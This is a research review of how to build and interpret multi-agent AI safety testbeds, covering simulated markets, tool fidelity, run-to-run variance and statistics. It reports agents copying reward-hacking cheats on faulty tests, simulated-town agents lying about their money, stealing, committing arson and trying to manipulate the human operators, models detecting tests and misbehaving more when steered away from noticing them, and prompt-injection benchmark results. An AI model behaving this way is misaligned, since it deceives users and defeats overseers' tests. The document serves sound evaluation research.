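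In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies gave about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates. The correlation between different models was 0.591. By the same calculation, 30 different models would give about as much information as 1.7 independent estimates, so mixing models helps only a little.

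Larger models also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, forecasts from 30 people would carry about as much information as 4.4 independent forecasts.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

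The evidence is less clear on which models are best to mix. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. The study of small models found no clear difference between pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families. If accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, a mixture of today's frontier models may be less varied than the number of developers suggests. All four studies used questions with a correct answer, so they cannot show how strongly agents' errors would be correlated in a market.

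Researchers can check for a false boycott by showing each agent the same listings and blocking contact between agents. If 95 of 100 still avoid the seller, communication is not the cause. The researchers can then run half the agents on a different model. If only the agents on the original model avoid the seller, the cause is probably a quirk of that model.

A more varied mix of models is not always more realistic. If most shoppers in deployment use one of two or three assistants, many agents will make the same mistake at once there too, and the honest seller will lose its customers. A testbed should therefore copy the mixture of models that its builders expect in deployment, and try other mixtures to see how much the results depend on the mixture. Mixing models also allows behaviour that needs two kinds of partner, such as the circular trades in CoffeeBench.

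### Simulated tools

Builders also need substitutes for the inboxes, databases and payment systems that agents use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts such environments into five levels of fidelity. The last column shows how many of the 40 main benchmarks in its May 2026 survey belong to each level.

| Level | What the agent works with | Benchmarks |
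|---|---|---|
| Static | Recorded logs, with nothing to act on | 0 |
| LLM-emulated | A language model that makes up each tool's response | 1 |
| Sandboxed | Real or structured tool interfaces in an isolated environment | 34 |
| Containerised | Real tools inside sealed containers | 4 |
| Live | Real websites and services | 1 |

All nine multi-agent benchmarks in the survey are at the sandboxed level, and all limit agents to a fixed set of tools.

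The LLM-emulated benchmark is ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 plays 311 tools. Emulation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified as real risks, so about 31 of every 100 reported failures would be false alarms. Li and colleagues give this as a false positive rate of 31.2%, but it doesn't measure how often ToolEmu wrongly flags safe behaviour.

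Emulated tools are especially risky in a market because they may not keep track of earlier events. A language model simulating a payment system might let a buyer spend the same $50 twice. An ordinary database prevents this, but conventional code can also be unrealistic, as BazaarBench's inspection tool was.

Li and colleagues report that more faithful environments produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety, a containerised benchmark where agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of safety-vulnerable tasks, with ToolEmu, where the failure rate was 23.9%. But 23.9% is the rate for ToolEmu's safest agent, as Li and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper, while the OpenAgentSafety figure is a range. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and tools, so the choice of agents and tasks could explain the whole gap. False alarms in ToolEmu could not explain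 it, because they would raise ToolEmu's failure rate and narrow the gap.

Li and colleagues' experiments allow a fairer comparison because they ran the same 12 models on two benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in the data agents read. On InjecAgent, which is sandboxed, ten models never followed the hidden instructions, one did so in 2% of cases and one in 42%. On AgentDojo, which is containerised, the rates ranged from 40% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% on InjecAgent to 100% on AgentDojo. This fits the claim about fidelity, but the attacks and tasks again differed, so the results do not show that fidelity was the cause.

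Fidelity probably matters, because real tools give an agent more ways to cause damage, and a model may behave better in an obviously fake environment if it recognises that it is being tested. To measure the effect, researchers would need to keep the tasks, agents and scoring the same and change only the tools. RAS-Eval, another benchmark in the survey, would suit this experiment because its 80 basic test cases can run with either simulated or real tools. In a multi-agent version, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent could process the same orders twice, once with an emulated payment system and once with working payment software that holds no real money.

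## Making results repeatable and comparable

Replacing the background agents or the tools can change a result, and so can running the same set-up twice. Researchers can repeat an experiment in three ways, each of which answers a different question:

- Replaying a log: a program feeds the recorded actions back through the environment without calling any model. This checks the bookkeeping and the scores.
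- Rerunning: researchers start the agents again under the same conditions. This shows how much of the result was due to chance.
- Replicating: researchers ask the same question in a new environment, with different goods, rules or models. This shows how widely the conclusion holds.

Suppose a seller's agent promises one phone to two buyers. Replaying the log will reproduce the double promise every time, because the log contains it. In a rerun, the agent might reject the second offer. On a platform that reserves items automatically, double promises might never happen, even if they were common in the original market.

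Replays take little compute and reproduce runs exactly, so they are a good way to apply a corrected scoring rule or a new LLM judge to old runs. They can't show what agents would have done under different instructions, because as soon as one agent departs from the log, the other agents' recorded replies no longer fit its messages.

### Why exact reruns fail

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can repeat the same draws by fixing the seed, the number that determines them.

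At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The output can still vary, because computers round their results, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A difference like this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks.

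Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why an agent's output can depend on how busy the server is. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The company's remedy is software that keeps the same order for every batch size but runs more slowly. Researchers can use it with open models on their own hardware, but they can't install it on a commercial provider's servers.

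*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs of agents that fix software bugs. The researchers ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on 500 tasks. Each combination's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and each difference changed what the agent read next.

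Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation, and it cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A team that uses this setting to make its results repeatable may therefore test a weaker agent than the one people will use.

In a market, small differences spread from agent to agent. Wang and colleagues repeated 1,000 decisions by each model they tested in BazaarBench, using the same prompt and market state. Between 4% and 8% of the actions changed. About 70 agents act in each two-hour step of that market. If they all vary this much, three to six of them would act differently in the first step of a rerun, and other agents would then respond to those differences.

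Message timing also makes results vary. In Magentic Marketplace, where agents run as separate programs and the first proposal usually wins, a restaurant could lose the sale because a provider's server responded slowly. BazaarBench avoids this by running in steps and carrying out each step's actions in a fixed order. But a fixed order could repeatedly favour the same agents when two want the same item. A builder could instead shuffle the order at each step and publish the seed.

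Models also change or disappear. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) compared agents that had talked to one another with agents that had not. For one DeepSeek model, the first group ran under the provider's model name "deepseek-chat" and the second under "deepseek-v4-flash", and the researchers had no record of the exact versions. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the conversation or from a change of model. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes, but warns that identical requests may still produce different outputs.

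The table adapts a classification by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, and adds message timing.

| What varies | What researchers can do | What they still can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Fix and publish the seed | Providers that ignore seeds or don't offer them |
| Rounding and server load | Run an open model with a fixed order of addition | Any model on a provider's servers |
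| The text each agent receives | Save the full input to every call | What the agent does with it |
| Order and timing of messages | Run the market in steps and record the order | Real delays, which the steps remove |
| Tools and websites | Use snapshots or recorded responses | Requests that nobody recorded |
| Model version | Use dated versions or open weights | When a company withdraws a model |

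### Matched conditions, different trajectories

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that models can be compared fairly even if runs can't be identical. (They are a different group from the one that studied haggling.) In their view, a fair comparison needs matched conditions, not identical trajectories. A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and the responses it receives.

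To compare two buyers' agents under matched conditions, a market test should give them the same restaurants, rules, background models and spending limits, but let their trajectories differ. One agent may ask a restaurant about parking while the other forgets to. If both received the same replies, the second would learn about the parking anyway, and the test would not measure this difference between them.

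The conditions that have to match depend on what researchers are comparing. To find out which of two models negotiates better, they should give both the same prompts, memory system and tools. To find out which of two companies' shopping agents works better, they should let each company supply its own, and match only the market and the budget. The winning agent's model may still be the worse negotiator, because a better memory system can make up for it. Zhu and colleagues also describe robustness tests, which keep the agent the same and vary the conditions, for example by changing the background model.

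Test conditions can differ in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a provider's content filter may block a request before the model sees it. In an ordinary benchmark this would look like a failed task, and in a safety test it could look like a refusal to cheat. Researchers should log blocked requests separately from the agent's own refusals.

Scoring also has to allow for different trajectories. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) generates several plans for each task and requires only the steps that appear in most of them, so agents don't lose marks for taking an unusual but valid route.

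Zhu and colleagues wrote mainly about single agents, and they say that applying their argument to safety tests needs more work. The main difficulty is background agents, which are part of the test conditions but respond to the tested agent and vary by chance. Using the same background model for every tested agent makes the conditions comparable on average, but not in any one run, so researchers need several runs for a fair comparison.

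Before a provider withdraws a background model, researchers can use what Zhu and colleagues call a bridge evaluation. They test a few models with the old background agents, which must still be available, and again with the new ones. If three models' fraud rates go from 10%, 15% and 20% to 13%, 18% and 23%, the two versions of the testbed can form one linked series. If the rates instead become 20%, 12% and 21%, the new agents have changed the ranking, and old and new scores should not appear in the same table.

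### How many observations a market provides

A market of 100 agents does not provide 100 independent observations, because the agents influence one another. One dishonest seller can affect a dozen buyers, and a price cut by one shop may spread to the rest. If a second market happens to have no dishonest seller, all its buyers do better.

Leslie Kish proposed a correction for this in 1965, for surveys that sample people in groups, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The correction is called the design effect:

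$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents measured in each market, and the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of total variation that lies between markets rather than between agents in the same market. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations. The same calculation gave about 1.1 independent estimates for 30 copies of one model.

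Suppose researchers measure 20 agents in each of three markets and $\rho$ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 60 agents provide as much information as 60 ÷ 4.8 = 12.5 independent ones. A margin of error calculated as if all 60 were independent is too small by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2. A margin calculated this way as 5 percentage points should be about 11.

Adding agents to the same markets barely helps. With 1,000 agents in each of the three markets, the 3,000 agents would provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. Fifteen markets of 20 agents, or 300 agents in total, would provide as much as 62.5 independent ones.

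The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and there is little evidence on what it should be. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, eight copies of one model discussed how to divide a public budget for 30 rounds, and estimates of $\rho$ ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. The highest estimate gives a design effect of about 1.9 for eight agents, or 3.5 for 20. The estimates come from answers to a personality questionnaire, so they may be a poor guide to $\rho$ for fraud or prices.

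The paper's main finding is that agents' questionnaire answers shifted more after a discussion than without one. This is weaker evidence of dependence than the title suggests, because agents could all shift without becoming more alike. About three-quarters of the extra shift also appeared in agents that made the same number of calls but wrote alone. But agents that read one another's messages can clearly influence one another, so the researchers are right to recommend treating each whole run as one observation.

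Following that advice requires more runs than most studies have. Suppose three markets get a new rule and three don't. There are 20 ways to divide six markets into two groups of three. Even if the three markets with the rule have the three lowest fraud rates, a two-sided exact test gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four markets in each group, the lowest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

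The same problem affects LLM judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model carried as much information as one to two independent ratings, so asking a judge ten times gives little protection against its mistakes.

### When agents affect one another

Treating some agents in a market can also change the results of the untreated agents they are compared with. For example, a market might have 20 sellers and 100 purchases a week, an average of five sales each. If researchers give ten sellers a new sales prompt, those ten might make seven sales each while the others make three. The prompt appears to add four sales per seller, but it has only moved customers from one group to the other. If all 20 sellers had the prompt, they would still average five sales each.

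To learn what happens when everyone adopts a change, such as a new prompt for sellers, researchers should usually assign it to whole markets, giving it to every seller in some markets and to none in others. Giving the change to only some agents within a market is appropriate for testing whether an agent gains an advantage over the others in its market, as in Project Deal's mixed runs.

BazaarBench gave adversarial instructions to 20 of its 100 agents, so its results apply to a market where a fifth of the traders are told to cheat. If every trader had such instructions, buyers might become more suspicious or have too few honest sellers to turn to.

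### What a saved state gains

Some markets start with better goods or more trusting buyers than others. If researchers compare one market under ordinary conditions with another under deadline pressure, these differences add noise. Starting both conditions from copies of one saved state removes most of this noise early in the runs.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the result in each condition, and $r$ the correlation between the results of two copies that start from the same state. The variance of the difference between them is

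$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

For two unrelated markets, $r$ is 0 and the variance is $2\sigma^2$. If $r$ is 0.7, the variance falls to $0.6\sigma^2$, so six pairs of copies are as informative as 20 pairs of unrelated markets.

The gain shrinks as the copies diverge. An agent in one copy might accept an offer that it rejects in the other, and a week later the two markets may have different prices and reputations. As $r$ falls towards 0, the variance rises back towards $2\sigma^2$. Researchers can slow the divergence by giving both copies the same random events, such as late deliveries and the choice of which agents act. They can also measure $r$ after one, three and seven days to see how long the saved state remains useful.

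Many runs from one state still describe only that state. A deadline may have a large effect where sellers have few goods and none where stock is plentiful. Suppose the true effect varies between states with standard deviation $\tau$, and each run adds noise with standard deviation $\omega$. With $S$ saved states and $k$ pairs of runs from each, the variance of the average effect is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{2\omega^2}{Sk}$$

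More reruns reduce only the second term. If $\tau$ is 4 percentage points and $\omega$ is 5, three states with one pair each give a standard error of 4.7 points. Five pairs from each state reduce it to 2.9, but no number of reruns of those three states can bring it below 2.3. Fifteen states with one pair each reduce it to 2.1.

However, by BazaarBench's call counts, building another 30-day market and running one pair from it takes about 38,000 model calls, compared with 12,000 for another pair from an existing market. In this example, reruns would at first reduce the error slightly more per model call, but only new markets could reduce it below 2.3 points.

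### BazaarBench's single runs

Wang and colleagues ran each combination of starting market, tested model and instructions once. To estimate the uncertainty, they randomly drew 20 agents from each market's 20 tested agents, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results from the saved records. They did this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty interval.

These intervals show how much a result depends on which agents researchers happened to test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals leave out the variation from new markets and from running the same week again. For example, after an adjustment for working inspections, adversarial instructions reduced the share of deals completed by 14.1 percentage points, with an interval from 10.8 to 17.4, but the full uncertainty is probably larger.

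The p-values have the same weakness. The fall in completed deals has a p-value of 0.008 after a correction for eight comparisons. With only three starting markets, there are eight ways to swap the two conditions within pairs, so an exact test that treats each market as one observation can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/8, or 0.25.

The largest effects, such as the fourfold rise in GPT-5.4's share of bad sales under adversarial instructions, are still hard to attribute to chance. But the 0.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 under ordinary instructions gives no reason to prefer either model. The evidence that deadlines affect buyers is in between. With deadlines, the share of completed purchases affected by a seller's false listing or double promise rose by 5.6 points, but the corrected p-value was 0.060, and Wang and colleagues chose all eight comparisons after the runs.

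Conditions also differed slightly between runs, which readers can allow for only because the researchers disclosed the differences in the paper's appendices. In four of the runs with ordinary instructions, agents had a shorter output limit for slightly more than the first simulated day. During the 30-day starting markets, the platform blocked listings that failed a check against the seller's inventory, while in the later runs it only recorded them. The two phases' rates of false listings therefore aren't comparable, even though both phases used the same ordinary instructions.

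Tests of individual agents also often rely on single runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 53.9% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same configuration, more than from all differences between configurations. On one workflow in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Opus and Qwen models had the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen's runs were inconsistent. For safety, the average of several runs may not be enough either. An agent that leaks a secret in 5% of runs will usually pass a single test, but over 20 runs it has a 64% chance of leaking at least once.

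### An example: how cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) used several of these precautions to study whether agents learn from one another to cheat. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents cheated by writing code that returned the faulty test's wrong answer. The faulty test gives researchers something to check behaviour against, as the known best outcome does in a small game, because an agent that passes it has almost certainly broken the rule against fitting code to the tests.

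When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read one another's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This doesn't prove that seeing a cheat was the cause, because every member of a team could independently cheat on a problem where cheating is tempting.

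Vaid therefore controlled what agents saw, giving new agents a planted record that contained a real agent's cheat and changing one feature of the record at a time. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, and adding a line that said an audit had reversed the decision lowered this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Agents apparently learned from the record both that cheating was permitted and how to do it successfully.

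The wording of the instructions also mattered. One sentence told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated, although being in a team may explain part of the difference. A paper that only summarised its prompts could easily have left the sentence out.

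Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a range for each predicted result. Preregistration like this stops a researcher from trying many comparisons and reporting only the striking ones. Outsiders can't yet check the protocols, which Vaid keeps in the project's own repository and plans to release when a journal publishes the article. The language models that confirmed each case of cheating were not told which condition it came from, unlike BazaarBench's judge.

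The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 live ones, and every agent saw the code of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

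These networks also show why the number of agents can be misleading. The study's total of 9,167 counts each of 2,292 agents once per round, and those agents belong to only 12 networks. The networks used just two programming problems, and cheating spread on one while no live agent cheated on the other. To learn which result is typical, researchers would need to test more problems rather than add agents to each network.

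The main finding held for some other models. When the record contained a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how companies' models rank may depend on the task.

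All 17 experiments involved programming. A marketplace builder could replicate the design by planting a completed sale of a phone with an overstated description. Some sellers would see the sale marked as approved by the platform, others would see it marked as reversed, and the rest would see no such sale. Assigning each version to whole markets would prevent sellers who saw different versions from influencing one another.

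### A minimum reporting list

Another team should be able to find all of the following in a paper or its published files:

- what the study compares (models, complete agents or market rules) and which conditions it held fixed
- the exact version of every model, including background agents and judges, with the dates of the runs
- every prompt in full, with the tools, memory settings and temperature
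- the environment's code, its starting data and saved states, and all random seeds
- an event log with the order of actions, the text each agent received, and any blocked or failed requests
- limits on tokens, time, money and retries, and what the runs actually used
- the scoring code, the judge's instructions and raw labels, and the results of human checks
- the number of separate markets and of runs from each saved state, as well as the number of agents
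- how the researchers calculated uncertainty, and which sources of variation they left out
- which comparisons they planned in advance, and every later change, excluded run and mismatch between conditions

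## Whether behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour in deployment

A study can satisfy every item on that list and still produce results that hold only in its own testbed. Suppose 9% of sales in a simulated market involve a double promise, and three other teams rerun the market and get the same figure. A company about to let agents sell real phones still doesn't know whether to expect 9%, 1% or 30%. It may not need to know, because some decisions depend only on whether a failure can happen, or on which of two designs prevents more of it.

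### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: a failure can happen | Agents sometimes promise one phone to two buyers | One case, confirmed by a ground-truth record, in conditions that could arise in deployment |
| Comparison: one design is safer than another | Reserving items automatically reduces double promises | Repeated runs in separate markets that differ only in the design, and a reason to think the simulation's flaws affect both designs alike |
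| Rate: a failure will happen this often | 2% of sales on this platform will involve a double promise | Realistic agents and situations in realistic proportions, and earlier forecasts that proved accurate |

Failure rates are the hardest to establish because they depend on how often agents get the chance to fail. Suppose a seller's agent promises the same item to two buyers in 20% of sales where a second buyer makes an offer before the first has paid, and never otherwise. If competing offers arise in half of simulated sales, the failure rate is 10%. If they arise in 2% of real sales, it is 0.4%. A forecast based on the simulated rate would be 25 times too high, even though the agent behaves the same way in both settings.

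A simulation that gets the rate of double promises wrong can still show which of two designs is better. If automatic reservation prevents nine in ten double promises, it will look better in both the simulated market and the real one. The comparison becomes unreliable when a flaw in the simulation affects one design more than the other. For example, simulated buyers who never complain would make a platform that relies on complaints look useless, but would not lower the score of a platform that inspects goods.

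### What the simulated-crime reports support

In spring 2026 the start-up Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents could vote, publish blogs, trade credits, punch one another, steal and burn down buildings.

The press presented the results as differences between models. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's town was a stable democracy with no crime, while Grok's died out within four days, after 183 crimes. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, links the crimes to the risks of real deployment. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the makers' view that a simulated world like this is the best way to find out how AI can behave in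 the real one.

The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's blog post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The other figures come from the company's paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
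| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The prompts, which the paper reproduces, make the crimes less surprising. Each agent has a need called Influence. It can restore this by passing proposals or writing blogs, or it can "assert social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)". The next sentence of the prompt is a warning that physical violence is criminal, so an agent that threw a punch was following one part of its prompt and breaking another. Agents need credits to stay alive, and the prompt includes instructions for stealing them along with a warning that theft is illegal. The description of the arson tool includes the instruction "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

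Every town had the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why Claude's agents never punched anyone in their own town and Gemini's often did. But the published figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues write that other runs had the same broad outcomes with different numbers, and they make no statistical claims about how models rank. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best. The crime totals are also misleading because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's and Grok's towns both had about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's total is higher because its agents survived.

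The paper's best evidence concerns lying. Agents in Claude's town told others that they had no credits and were about to shut down, although the ledger showed that they had credits to spend. An LLM judge flagged suspicious messages, and the researchers checked them against the ledger and found that only 12 of the judge's 28 accusations in the mixed town were correct. The 18 confirmed messages in Claude's town represent fewer separate lies, since one plea sent to five agents counts five times. Still, nothing in the prompt suggests lying about one's balance, and a deployed buyer's agent could easily do something similar by falsely telling a seller that it has little money.

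Two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three offences in 8,168 actions. Emergence AI concludes on its blog that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The paper's account fits retaliation at least as well. After another agent burned down its home twice, a Claude agent threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. Researchers could test between the two explanations by placing a Claude agent among agents whose crimes never affect it.

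The reports therefore support the claim that agents can use tools described as criminal in their instructions, and can lie about money without being told to. They are much weaker evidence for comparing models, and they provide no basis for estimating how often agents would do these things in deployment. The counts are also inconsistent. The paper lists 237 crimes for the mixed town, while the blog lists 352, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to one agent in a table but 56 in the text. Emergence AI says it is not making causal claims about the models.

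### When researchers build in the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) contains a useful test for prompts like these. An instruction is suspect if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. This test is one of six principles, abbreviated PIMMUR, for judging simulated societies. The paper applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers, 33 of which simulate markets and prices. The last two columns show the percentage of studies that met each principle, excluding those that reported too little to judge.

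| Principle | What it requires | Example of a breach | All | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or role | Every agent is "a helpful assistant" | 85.4 | 96.3 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt invents a tally of other agents' votes | 92.6 | 100 |
| Memory | Agents retain information between rounds | Each agent rewords a message and forgets it | 83.5 | 95.7 |
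| Minimal-Control | Prompts don't steer agents towards the expected result | A study of bias tells agents to be biased | 46.7 | 36.7 |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | The prompt closely follows a famous experiment | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| Realism | Researchers check results against data on real people | The only check is a textbook equation | 36.1 | 39.4 |

At least 91.1% of the studies broke one or more principles, and only 14 clearly met all six. The Minimal-Control figure may overstate how often studies broke that principle, because language models made the judgments and agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The models tended to mistake personality descriptions, which give agents useful variety, for attempts to steer the agents.

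To test whether models recognise experiments, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They asked each model to name the experiment and predict its outcome, and other models marked the answers. The six were right in 65.2% of cases. A study failed if at least three of the six recognised it. No study of simple bargaining games passed, but 87.5% of studies of open-ended societies did. In an earlier test, older models recognised the experiment in 50.8% of cases, but that test covered only 39 papers, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

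Recognising an experiment need not change the result, so the researchers also reran five published studies under the principles:

- In a study of fake news, the prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that line, the share of agents that believed the false story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%.
- In a study of friends and enemies, the share of three-agent groups that fitted a textbook theory fell from 60.7% to 34.4% when agents had to work out relationships from conversation.
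- In a game of passing on a message, meaning drifted faster once the researchers removed an instruction to be accurate.
- Agents followed the majority less when they heard opinions in a discussion instead of reading a tally.
- In a study of growing social networks, a few agents still ended up with most of the friends, as in the original.

Some of these reruns changed several things at once. Working out who is friends with whom is harder than reading a list, so confusion could have contributed to the fall in the second study. A step-by-step version separates the causes better. Interaction alone made almost no difference, varied profiles lowered the share by 14 points, and hiding the theory brought the total fall to 26 points. If the steps were cumulative, as they appear to have been, awareness of the theory accounts for roughly half the fall.

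The principles are for studies that draw conclusions about human society. A safety testbed is for studying how a group of machines behaves, so it can depart from some of them. For example, researchers studying fraud can instruct some agents to cheat, as in BazaarBench, provided they are testing the instruction itself and don't report the cheating as spontaneous.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

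A model may detect that it is being tested without recognising the particular experiment. Researchers look for this evaluation awareness by asking the model, reading its reasoning or examining its internal activity.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell logs of tests from logs of real use. They collected 746 logs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models answer up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a real workflow or an assessment. A log's score is the share of answers that point to a test. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test log scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, a measure known as AUROC. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

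The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of how much models suspect a test when nobody asks, because the question itself prompts them to think about tests. A model could also pretend not to know that it is being tested.

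The choice of logs can distort the score. Every model that Li and colleagues tested rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those written by other models, and which model wrote the log accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for real logs. A marketplace builder who compared simulated sales by GPT agents with real sales by Claude agents might therefore measure a difference in writing style. Using the same model for both sets of logs would largely avoid this.

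How often models mention in their reasoning that they are being tested varies widely between tests. Li and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every condition.

A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from real chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did. The test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the real ones from public chats, so the pattern could partly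 reflect differences in topic and style and does not prove awareness.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

If an agent recognises that it is being tested, the results of a safety test could be biased in either direction. A seller's agent that suspects a test may behave more honestly than it would in deployment, or it may cheat more because it has concluded that the buyers don't exist and nobody will lose any money.

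The strongest evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from steering experiments, which alter the model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. This suggests that the original scores made it look safer than it was, though steering can alter more than the intended trait.

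Other results suggest that test awareness has only a small effect on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only weak links between detecting a test, behaving differently in it and responding to steering, but it examined behaviour in depth in just one open model.

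These findings are compatible, because recognising a test may change a model's behaviour only when the scenario gives it a reason to act differently, for instance when cheating would be profitable. An average over ordinary tasks would then hide the effect. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside group that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

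There is little evidence from simulated markets. The audit of 576 studies shows that models can often guess what a market experiment is about, but it does not show that they trade differently as a result. Emergence AI reports that one agent began testing whether its public posts could manipulate the humans running the simulation. This shows that agents in a long-running world can notice that it is simulated, but it is a single anecdote, and the company did not measure any effect on crime.

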